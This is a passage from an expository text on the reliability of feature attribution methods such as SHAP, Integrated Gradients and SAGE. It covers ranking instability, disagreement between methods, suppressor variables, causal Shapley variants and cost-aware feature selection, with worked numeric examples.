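- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
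- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the earlier sense of scores adding up.

Suppose training can produce a model $f$ in which feature $j$ has a higher score than feature $k$, and a model $f'$ in which $k$ has the higher score. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps this order for $f'$, so it isn't faithful to $f'$. Putting $k$ above $j$ causes the same problem with $f$. Therefore, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

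The proof is sound, but it shows only that one fixed ranking can't match two models whose rankings differ. In practice, correlation between two features doesn't guarantee that training will produce both orders. In data from LendingClub, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found that their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. Reversals are likely only when correlated features also have similar importance. The paper's abstract describes the ranking of any collinear (strongly correlated) pair as a coin flip, but this is true only of interchangeable features.

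*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step but can't verify that the axioms describe real training. The main theorem needs no axioms beyond its premise about the two models. The numerical bounds need several more, including one that assumes scores are proportional to the number of splits. This was not exactly true on a breast cancer dataset, where the score per split varied by about 35% of its mean for single-split trees and 66% for trees six levels deep.

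The preprint also misdescribes the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that no attribution method can be both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP are both, and the theorem limits only what people can conclude from the scores these methods produce.

### How often retraining changes the order

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds and compared the scores of every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. By this standard 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

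A dataset counts as unstable if it has a single unstable pair, even if neither feature matters much, so 68% is not the chance that retraining changes the top feature. The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to catch every pair near the 10% threshold. It gives the chance of catching such a pair as about 60% in one place and 32% in another. The 68% could also be too high. The paper calculates that a pair that reverses in only 5% of models would still cross the threshold 7.5% of the time. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have a 79% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. The datasets come mostly from a benchmark collection, and the paper warns that carefully prepared commercial data may be less affected.

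A simulation in the same paper used 10,000 artificial loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and 25 models that differed only in their random seeds. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the researchers used.

Some apparent effects of retraining come from the attribution method's random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources of variation by using one seed for training and another for the explanation. Caraker and colleagues made a similar check on neural networks trained on the breast cancer data. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of feature pairs were unstable. When they ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one network, 11% were unstable with 50 background cases and 4% with 200. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks.

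Fixing the training seed makes a ranking repeatable but doesn't remove the cause of the instability. In another experiment on the same data, changing only the seed of a boosted-tree model made 67 pairs unstable. Keeping the seed fixed but training on different random samples of 80% of the cases still made 45 pairs unstable.

Permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled, is also unstable. It was unstable for 91% of the breast cancer pairs, compared with 41% for TreeSHAP. Of the pairs that were unstable under TreeSHAP, 97% were also unstable under permutation importance, but this is weak evidence of a common cause because 91% would be expected by chance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' reversal rates is better evidence.

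### Averaging over models, and the price of ties

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains many models and averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP score over them. If the average difference between two features is small compared with its uncertainty, DASH treats them as tied. It achieves stability by leaving some features unranked relative to each other. A tie is the right answer for interchangeable features, because any order between them would be due to chance in training.

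On simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals from between 16% and 19% to between 3% and 4%. It worked less well for two nearly equivalent measurements of tumour cells in the breast cancer data, their perimeter and area. Single models reversed this pair 48% of the time, and averages over 25 models still did so 30% of the time. The paper's summary nevertheless says that 25 models bring the rate below 1%. Its own formula explains why this can't be true in general. To get the order right 95% of the time, the number of models $M$ must be at least

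$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between the two average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For perimeter and area, $\Delta$ is about 0.15 times $\sigma$, so ordering them reliably would take about 120 models.

An average over many refits also describes what a training procedure tends to produce, whereas the lender refuses an applicant with one particular model. If that model uses only stated income, the average will assign importance to both incomes and misdescribe this decision. For someone debugging a deployed model, the paper recommends reporting that model's own scores with a warning that they are unstable. The average is better for a researcher who wants a finding that others can replicate.

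### Conditional scores and changes to the model

The choice of removal rule also affects how much retraining matters. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, studied methods that compute scores by removing features, including SHAP. They proved that when a model $f$ changes to $f'$, the Shapley scores of an input with $d$ features satisfy

$$\lVert \phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\;\max|f-f'|.$$

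The left-hand side measures the overall change in scores as the square root of the sum of squared changes. With single-baseline or marginal removal, the maximum on the right covers all possible inputs, including ones that never occur. With conditional removal, it covers only realistic inputs.

The lender's original and refitted formulas give the same result for every real applicant, so the conditional scores can't change. For the applicant with incomes of 40 and one late payment, they are +5, +5 and 0 under both formulas. With marginal scores, all the credit moves to stated income, because the formulas give different results for impossible applicants whose two incomes differ.

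Caraker and colleagues claim that their theorem also applies to conditional scores when the features have equal causal effects. Their supporting experiment used a mode of the SHAP software that, as they acknowledge, doesn't compute conditional scores exactly. When two features are exact copies, conditional removal always gives them equal scores, so their order can't reverse. When features are only highly correlated, two good models can make slightly different predictions for real cases, which is enough to reverse two nearly equal scores. Conditional removal can therefore keep the sizes of the scores steady without guaranteeing their order.

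Some differences between models are deliberate. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that a model's owner can keep LIME and SHAP scores from revealing a feature the model uses.

### Small changes to the input

If a tiny change to an input leaves the prediction almost the same, people expect the scores to stay almost the same too. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that minor changes to an image could alter the scores substantially while preserving the prediction. Lin and colleagues worked out when removal-based methods are safe from this. For Shapley scores with a single baseline or marginal removal, a change from $x$ to $x'$ satisfies

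$$\lVert \phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2.$$

Here $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves in any direction. A model with a small $L$ therefore has stable scores. A decision tree's output jumps at each split, so it has no finite $L$ and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Conditional removal has a larger bound, with $L$ replaced by $L + 2BM$. $B$ is the largest size the prediction can have, and $M$ measures how quickly the distribution of the missing features changes when the known ones change. $M$ is zero if the features are independent, but it can be very large if one feature is almost determined by the others, because a small change in the known values may then imply very different values for the missing ones. Conditional scores therefore have a worse guarantee against changes to the input, although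 their guarantee against changes to the model is better.

Both guarantees are loose. Raising both of an applicant's incomes by $1,000 lowers each income's score by 0.25 points, an overall change of 0.35, while the bound for marginal scores is 24.6. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often too conservative, but their experiments confirm that networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$, had steadier Shapley scores on wine-quality data and handwritten digits.

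Gradient-based methods need a stricter condition that limits how quickly the slopes change. The output of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ never changes faster than its inputs, but the function fails this condition because its slopes jump where the inputs are equal. That is why its Integrated Gradients scores changed abruptly in the earlier example and its Shapley scores didn't.

### A benchmark that keeps the prediction fixed

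Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compared maps of attribution scores before and after altering photographs, using four attribution methods and four networks. They rotated the photographs 15 degrees, shifted them 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise or compressed them as JPEG files. They discarded every case in which the predicted class changed, because the scores should change when they explain a different prediction.

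The table gives averages for ImageNet photographs. The paper reports rank correlations on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship, and the table converts them to the usual scale, where 0 means no relationship. The last column shows approximately how many of the 100 highest-scoring values stayed in the top 100, calculated from the paper's measure of overlap.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Still in the top 100 |
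|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 11 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 7 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 13 |

GradientSHAP is a sampling-based relative of Integrated Gradients. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar call the rank correlations of both methods moderate, but they are weak on the usual scale. Grad-CAM was the most stable method for every combination of network and image collection. The researchers attribute this partly to its coarse maps, which have only 7 × 7 cells before enlargement and so smooth out local changes. They also stress that a method can be perfectly stable while always highlighting the wrong features.

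The benchmark overstates some of the instability. It compares maps position by position without rotating the second map back, so a map that correctly followed an object through a rotation would count as less stable. It also includes cases where the network's confidence fell sharply but its top prediction stayed the same. In those cases, the total of the scores from a complete method with a fixed baseline has to change.

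The finding that geometric changes disturb scores more than changes of light or noise is also mainly a comparison of rotation with noise, because very few of the other altered images kept their predicted class. On average, only 0.1% of shifted images, 0.8% of brightened ones and 1.0% of compressed ones did, compared with about a third of the rotated and noisy ones. The low figures are partly due to using networks that had no extra training for two of the three image collections.

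### When methods disagree

People who compare attribution methods often find that the methods disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. The data scientists cared most about which features came top, what order they were in and whether their signs matched. All but one said that the scores weren't numerically comparable between methods.

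Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One of their datasets, COMPAS, has seven features describing criminal defendants in the United States. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings in multiple cases. Disagreement was worse for a classifier of news articles, where most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

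The results for images depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Much of this disagreement comes from the methods' formulas. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients measure something closer to a contribution. On the COMPAS data, the methods within each pair agreed strongly, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Even the lender's linear formula produces this conflict. For the applicant with incomes of 20 and no late payments, Integrated Gradients gives +10, +10 and −5 against the average applicant, while the plain gradient is −0.25, −0.25 and +5. Every sign is reversed and late payments move from the smallest score to the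 largest, yet both sets of scores are correct because they measure different things.

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if the methods share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of altered inputs. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same model output and use the same features. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also notes that changing the baseline alone can make a relevant feature seem irrelevant. In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues found low agreement between SHAP and their guarantee-based scores on some datasets, but this does not indicate an error, because the two compute different quantities.

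### How people choose, and why agreement isn't proof

Practitioners seldom resolve disagreements by asking which quantity they need. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies (or 24; the paper gives both figures) pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When the explanations disagreed, participants could choose one or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. The sample was small. The researchers also selected the examples to show different levels of agreement, so the study is better evidence about how people choose than about how often methods conflict.

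Trusting only the features on which several methods agree can still mislead, because methods with the same assumptions can make the same mistake. For example, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both miss the black ball described earlier, so the two should not be counted as independent evidence.

Developers can also deliberately increase agreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of a model's training objective, which lets developers control how much they get. This may be useful if it leads to a simpler model that is easier to explain. But high agreement then partly reflects the training objective, so it isn't independent evidence that the scores are right.

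Even when sound methods agree completely, their agreement is evidence only about the quantity they all measure. Integrated Gradients and the single-baseline Shapley formula give verified income exactly the same score, even though the lender could do without that column.

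## Do high scores mark the features that matter for the outcome?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores describe a model's output, so a high score doesn't show that a feature helps predict the true outcome, let alone causes it. A model can depend on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. It can also not use an informative feature because another one carries the same information, as with verified income in the lender's refitted formula.

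### Suppressor variables

An unrelated feature can get a high score even when the model is perfect. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe two measurements. The first contains the outcome $y$ plus a disturbance $d$, and the second contains only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The disturbance is independent of the outcome, so $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting $y$. But the model $x_1 - x_2$ is always right because the subtraction cancels the disturbance. A linear model can cancel the shared noise in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data in the same way. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it lets a model suppress noise in another feature. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a disease may be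 related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may still need age to judge whether a reading is high.

Suppose $y$ and $d$ are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. When $x_1$ is 2 or −2, it reveals the outcome by itself, but when it is 0, either outcome is possible. The table gives the SHAP scores for two of the four possible inputs, both with $y = 1$.

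| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Prediction | Scores, marginal removal | Scores, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | (+2, −1) | (+1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | 1 | (0, +1) | (+½, +½) |

Marginal removal attributes the second prediction entirely to $x_2$. Over all four inputs, both features have a mean absolute score of 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same scores as marginal removal, and the plain gradient is always (1, −1).

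Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version where the noise in the two features is only partly shared. The suppressor got a non-zero score from the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and SHAP with either kind of removal. Keeping only the top-scoring features doesn't reliably exclude the suppressor, because its weight can be more than twice the informative feature's.

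A deletion test wouldn't reveal the problem either. Replacing $x_2$ with its average of 0 raises the model's mean squared error from 0 to 1, so $x_2$ would look important in that test too.

### Is the suppressor's score a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues consider it a failure of the methods. They propose that an attribution method should have the statistical association property, meaning that a non-zero score always indicates an association between the feature and the outcome:

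$$\phi_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ and } y \text{ are not independent}.$$

They argue that the usual purposes of attributions all require this property. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease may reject a good model because age has a high score. A researcher looking for new associations may report one that doesn't exist. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute may conclude that the model discriminates, when it is using the attribute to remove an irrelevant group difference from another feature. In the example above, the output of $x_1 - x_2$ is statistically independent of $x_2$ because the model subtracts it.

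But $x_2$ does improve the prediction. With $x_1$ alone, the best possible model has a mean squared error of 0.5, because half the time it can only guess. Adding $x_2$ reduces the error to 0. *Submodularity in Statistics* (2015) observes that, in extreme cases, important features can be identified only in the context of many others. Scoring each feature by its own association with the outcome would miss them. It would also give zero to both coin flips in the earlier example, where the outcome depends on whether the flips differ.

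Some methods do give the suppressor zero. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. That zero is correct for the researcher looking for associations, but a hospital would be wrong to stop recording $x_2$ because of it. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve all these purposes. The doctor's mistake is to infer that age is related to the disease because the model uses it, and a user can avoid that mistake without a different score.

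### The Bank Underground test

Suppressors are one consequence of correlated features. Cickovic and Serafino (2026) ran a broader test in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground. They measured how well common methods recover a known ranking of features. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so the weights gave the true ranking. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, and a few were stronger. Cickovic and Serafino consider this pattern typical of credit-risk and economic data.

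They trained four models on each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. For the top ten features, they compared each ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation. They repeated this 500 times.

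With independent features, every method recovered the ranking almost perfectly, and the results hardly varied between runs. With correlated features, the median correlations typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and the correlation was negative in some runs. For comparison, if the top feature of ten drops to last place and the others keep their order, the correlation is 0.45. In many runs, one of the three most important features fell far down the list or out of the top ten, and features with little or no true importance entered the top ten.

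The rankings were therefore reliable when the features were independent, the outcome was linear and there were 1,000 rows per feature. The second dataset was the same size and also had a linear outcome, so the drop in reliability there is good evidence that correlation between features can make rankings less reliable on its own. The test doesn't show how the methods would perform with less data or a non-linear outcome.

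It is weaker evidence that the explanation methods are at fault. Cickovic and Serafino describe the misranked features as driving both the outcome and the model's behaviour, but the test compares the scores only with the weights that generated the outcome. Equally accurate models can rely on correlated features differently, as the lender's refitted formula does, so scores that describe a model correctly can still disagree with the true ranking. Linear regression should be the easiest case, because with this much data its fitted weights are normally close to the true ones, and marginal SHAP scores follow the fitted weights. A large fall for linear regression would require near-duplicate features, a lot of noise, or features with unequal spreads, which change the SHAP ranking but not the ranking by weight.

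The source of the error matters little to someone who wants to learn about the outcome, because the ranking is wrong either way. Ayad (2025) also found that importance estimates are sensitive to properties of the data, using synthetic data and tree-based models. Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated features into meaningful groups, such as credit behaviour or demographics, and reporting one score per group. They acknowledge that defining the groups can become a research project in itself when there are many correlated features.

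### Scoring the reduction in error

Other measures bring the true outcome into the calculation. SAGE, which Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2020, keeps the Shapley formula but divides the reduction in the model's average error instead of a single prediction. Its value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f_\varnothing)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f_S(x_S))\big],$$

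where $\ell$ is the loss, such as squared error, $f_S$ is the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, and $f_\varnothing$ is its prediction when none are. The result is one global score per feature, and the scores add up to the whole reduction in error.

In the suppressor example, the squared error is 1 when neither feature is known, 0.5 with $x_1$, 1 with $x_2$ and 0 with both. Revealing $x_1$ reduces the error by 0.5 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its SAGE score, the average of the two, is 0.75. Revealing $x_2$ reduces the error by 0 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25.

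A simpler measure, called LOCO (leave one covariate out), is the rise in error after refitting the model without one feature. It estimates the predictive value $R^*_{-j} - R^*$ defined at the start. Here the error rises by 1 without $x_1$ and by 0.5 without $x_2$.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP score, marginal removal | 1 | 1 |
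| SAGE, conditional removal | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| SAGE, marginal removal | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving the feature out and refitting | 1 | 0.5 |

The removal rule affects SAGE as much as it affects SHAP. Under marginal removal, when only $x_2$ is known, the average output of $x_1 - x_2$ is $-d$. Guessing $-d$ instead of 0 raises the error from 1 to 2. This increase cancels the reduction from adding $x_2$ after $x_1$, so the suppressor $x_2$ gets a score of zero even though the model needs it.

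The refitting scores in this example add up to 1.5, which is more than the total reduction, because each feature gets credit for the part of the reduction that requires both. When features are redundant, the scores add up to less than the total. The lender's formula reduces the squared error by 61, which conditional SAGE divides into 18 for each income and 25 for late payments. Refitting gives 0 for each income and 25 for late payments. Both results are correct, but a lender that dropped every feature with a score of zero would lose both incomes. The lender has to drop one feature, refit and measure the others again.

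*Feature Importance* (2023) finds that correlation between features distorts both Shapley values and LOCO. It also questions whether the Shapley axioms are suitable for measuring feature importance, since it isn't clear why a feature's importance in the full model should depend on every smaller model, or what a Shapley value of 7.2 means.

### Choosing features by their Shapley values

Analysts often choose features by ranking them by mean absolute SHAP score and keeping the top few. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the Shapley axioms do not apply directly to this task, because selection produces a set of features rather than a division of credit. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions* (Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka, 2024) reports that Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) showed that Shapley-based selection isn't guaranteed to find the best subset, even with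 SAGE, although SAGE did better than SHAP.

The difficulty comes from averaging. A Shapley value includes a feature's contribution when few other features are known, but someone choosing a set of features needs to know what each one adds to the rest of the set. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, illustrate this with a chain in which each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise of variance 1:

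$$X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y.$$

Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing to the prediction of $Y$. But $X_1$ reduces the squared error by 1 if it is added first, and $X_2$ reduces it by 2. A Shapley value averages a feature's reduction over all six orders in which the three features can be added. The values for $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, so the two redundant features get 39% of the credit.

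The ranking can also lead an analyst to keep the wrong features. Suppose $Y$ also includes an independent feature $W$ with a variance of 0.5. Its Shapley value is 0.5, so it ranks below $X_2$, which has 0.83. Keeping the top two features, $X_3$ and $X_2$, reduces the error by 3, but keeping $X_3$ and $W$ would reduce it by 3.5.

MinShap uses a feature's minimum contribution across all orders instead of its average, so a feature counts as important only if it adds something in every order. In the chain, the minimum is 0 for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and 1 for $X_3$. Zheng and Raskutti prove that MinShap identifies exactly the non-redundant features if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set.

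A suppressor breaks that condition. It adds nothing on its own, so its minimum is zero and MinShap discards it, even though perfect prediction requires it. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the outcome never influences a feature. This assumption substantially limits the proof's use in medicine, where many test results are effects of the disease being predicted.

In simulations with 20 features and 3,000 cases, Zheng and Raskutti compared the sets of features that each method chose in 100 repetitions. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO, which tended to choose irrelevant features. Most of LOCO's disadvantage disappeared when they ran it on many random halves of the data and kept the features it chose in at least 80% of them, but this took much longer.

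The amount of data matters for the averaged scores too. In 2024, Wallsberger and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked features of a boosted-tree model were the six that determined the class in synthetic data. They compared mean absolute SHAP scores with SAGE and with Shapley effects, which divide the variance of the model's output among the features. With 100 cases of the rarer class per feature, all three methods almost never found the right six. With 200, SAGE and Shapley effects found them most of the time, while SHAP rarely did. Using the true outcome can't fully explain this advantage, because Shapley effects, like SHAP, don't use it. The models separated the two classes almost perfectly throughout, so good predictions didn't show that the selection was correct.

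### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Even a measure that uses the true outcome can't determine what causes it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. The breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes, and 15% of patients have it.

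If the reading is 140, the probability of diabetes is about 93% after an average breakfast ($C = 60$) but about 2% after a large one ($C = 100$), because the food explains the high reading. The breakfast is a suppressor, and conditional Shapley values give the large breakfast a score of −30 percentage points. Someone who read this score as a causal effect would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

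Several variants of the Shapley value use causal knowledge, but they use it differently:

- Asymmetric Shapley values, the tie-breaking proposal described earlier for duplicate features, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) introduced them on the grounds that the four standard axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models.
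- Causal Shapley values keep all the orders, but treat the known features as if someone had set them, and average the model's output.
- Do-Shapley values also set the known features, but average the true outcome.
- Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley values set only the other features and merely observe the one they are scoring.

The table applies them to the patient with a reading of 140 and a breakfast of 100, assuming a model that predicts the exact probability. The prediction of 2% is 13 percentage points below the average of 15%. All figures are rounded.

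| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | −30 | +17 | −13 |
| Causal Shapley | −35 | +23 | −13 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 0 | −13 | −13 |
| Do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +17 | +17 |

Causal Shapley values still give the breakfast a large negative score, because they measure the entry's effect on the model's output, and the entry does lower it. Do-Shapley values are zero because neither eating breakfast nor changing a glucose reading would give anyone diabetes. These values are correct about causes but can't explain why the reading is useful for diagnosis. The cc-Shapley scores match the intuition that high glucose is a sign of diabetes and breakfast is not. However, they aren't complete, because they add up to +17 for a prediction that is 13 points below average.

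All the causal variants require a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Martin and Haufe write that a valid graph often takes expert knowledge to obtain, and their method also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several of the measured ones. Algorithms can recover the graph from data in special cases, such as linear relationships with noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. Martin and Haufe used such an algorithm on 3,000 simulated systems of that kind. Their test on real data used measurements of eight proteins with an established graph. In images, a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next, so there is no obvious graph. Cickovic and Serafino consider causal versions of SHAP impractical for routine use, because most projects lack a well-specified graph and the calculations take a lot of computing.

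A mistake in the graph can greatly change the scores. If an analyst drew the arrow from glucose to breakfast instead of the reverse, the patient's asymmetric score for breakfast would change from 0 to −59, and the score for glucose would change from −13 to +46.

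## What does a score mean once costs are brought in?

An ordinary attribution score leaves out two costs that affect a feature's importance. One is the cost of obtaining the feature's value, and the other is the cost of acting on a wrong prediction, which is often higher for one kind of mistake than for another. The lender's $20 payslip check and the free entry on the application form have the same score, and a score of +5 points is the same whether the loan is $1,000 or $50,000.

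### Three ways to combine a score with a price

Let $\phi_i$ be a feature's global score and $c_i$ its acquisition cost. The cost-normalised score is the ratio

$$\frac{\phi_i}{c_i},$$

which ranks features by score per dollar or per minute.

A budgeted choice instead looks for the set of features $S$ with the highest total score that costs no more than a budget $k$:

$$\max_S \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le k.$$

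Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, because it resembles packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size. The budget can be in dollars, minutes or, for language models, tokens.

The net form subtracts the cost from the score:

$$\phi_i - \lambda c_i.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the minimum score a feature must have for each dollar it costs. A feature is worth having if the result is positive.

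The table shows the ratio and the net form for the lender's features. The scores are the conditional SAGE scores from the last section, which divide up the reduction in squared error. The last row shows how much each feature reduces the error when the lender adds them from cheapest to most expensive.

| | Stated income | Late payments | Verified income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 18 | 25 | 18 |
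| Acquisition cost | $0 | $2 | $20 |
| Score per dollar | undefined | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Net score, λ = 0.5 | 18 | 24 | 8 |
| Reduction when added in order of cost | 36 | 25 | 0 |

The payslip check has a positive ratio and a positive net score, yet it adds nothing once the lender has the stated income. Both figures are positive because they use the credit that the Shapley formula split between the two copies. The ratio is also in squared percentage points of error per dollar, so the lender can't tell whether 0.9 is enough without deciding how many dollars a squared percentage point of error is worth.

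### CoAI and the ambulance crew

*CoAI* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2022) applied the budgeted choice to medical predictions. Its main example was acute traumatic coagulopathy, a clotting disorder that affects up to 30% of severely injured patients. Hospitals diagnose it with a blood test, so a prediction made in the ambulance would give them more time to prepare.

The data covered 14,463 emergency admissions to one trauma centre, with 45 features that were available before arrival. Erion and colleagues asked staff at three emergency medical services how long each feature takes to obtain, and used the average answer as its cost. They set the cost to zero for anything known at dispatch, such as the location, and for procedures such as CPR, because the crew only has to record whether it performed them. On average, the respondents were willing to spend 50 seconds on a prediction tool. PACT,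 an existing risk score for the same condition, needs about 8 minutes of data gathering.

CoAI trains a model on all the features and computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP score. It then solves the knapsack problem for the chosen budget and trains a new model on only the selected features. The results below are given as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it.

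| Model | Time to gather the features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| PACT | 8 minutes | 0.81 |
| CoAI | 8 minutes | 0.84 |
| CoAI | 50 seconds | 0.82 |

The 8-minute version did as well as a model that used every feature and took more than 10 minutes. Erion and colleagues estimate that if crews across the United States accepted four false alarms for each correct one, PACT would catch 44,699 of about 120,000 cases a year and the 50-second version would catch 59,301. They extrapolated this estimate from a single trauma centre.

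Erion and colleagues refitted PACT to their own data, which improved it substantially and made the comparison with CoAI fairer. But PACT is a logistic regression on six features, while CoAI used boosted trees and could draw on free dispatch information, so the difference in AUC doesn't show how much the SHAP scores or the knapsack contributed.

Cost-efficient gradient boosting, which adds a penalty the first time a model splits on an expensive feature, was a closer comparison for CoAI. CoAI had the higher average AUC across budgets over 100 random splits of the data. The same was true in a second dataset of 13,442 people from a US health survey, with Medicare prices as the feature costs.

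In a third dataset, of 142,139 intensive-care stays, CoAI needed three features to beat a standard mortality score that uses 27. However, every feature in that dataset had the same cost, so the knapsack, the ratio and a plain ranking by score all choose the same features. The result therefore supports the SHAP ranking but not CoAI's treatment of costs.

### Ranking by ratio can waste part of a budget

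Suppose a clinic can spend 10 units on three possible tests.

| Test | Score | Cost | Score per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |
| C | 6.5 | 5 | 1.3 |

Buying tests in order of the ratio gives A and B, for a total score of 13, and leaves one unit of the budget, which is too little to buy anything else. B and C cost exactly 10 and have a total score of 13.5. The net form can't be used to select this pair either. A test with a positive cost has a positive net score exactly when its ratio exceeds $\lambda$, so any $\lambda$ low enough to include C also includes A.

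The loss is small here, and it can never exceed the score of the first feature that doesn't fit. It is therefore usually minor when each feature takes up a small part of the budget, but it can be severe when one feature takes up most of it. With the same budget of 10, a test that scores 2 and costs 1 has a better ratio of score to cost than one that scores 10 and costs 10. Buying the cheap test first leaves too little for the other, so the clinic ends up with a score of 2 instead of 10.

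Erion and colleagues report that ranking by ratio worked reasonably well on the trauma data, but not as well as the knapsack with retraining. They say this is because ranking adds features in a fixed order, whereas the best set may drop a feature as the budget grows. In the clinic example, A belongs to the best pair when the budget is 9 but not when it is 10. In the trauma data, CoAI sometimes removed features such as the patient's pulse when more time became available.

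### Redundant features spoil the total

The knapsack solution is the set of features with the highest total score, which isn't necessarily the set that predicts best. Suppose two features are copies of a signal worth 10, so each scores 5, and an independent feature is worth 6. All three cost the same, and the budget covers only one. Every rule based on these scores picks the independent feature, although either copy alone would be worth 10.

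Choosing by score can also lead to the opposite mistake, buying both copies. Suppose there is room for two features and the independent one is worth 4. The copies have the two highest scores, but together they are worth 10, while one copy and the independent feature would be worth 14.

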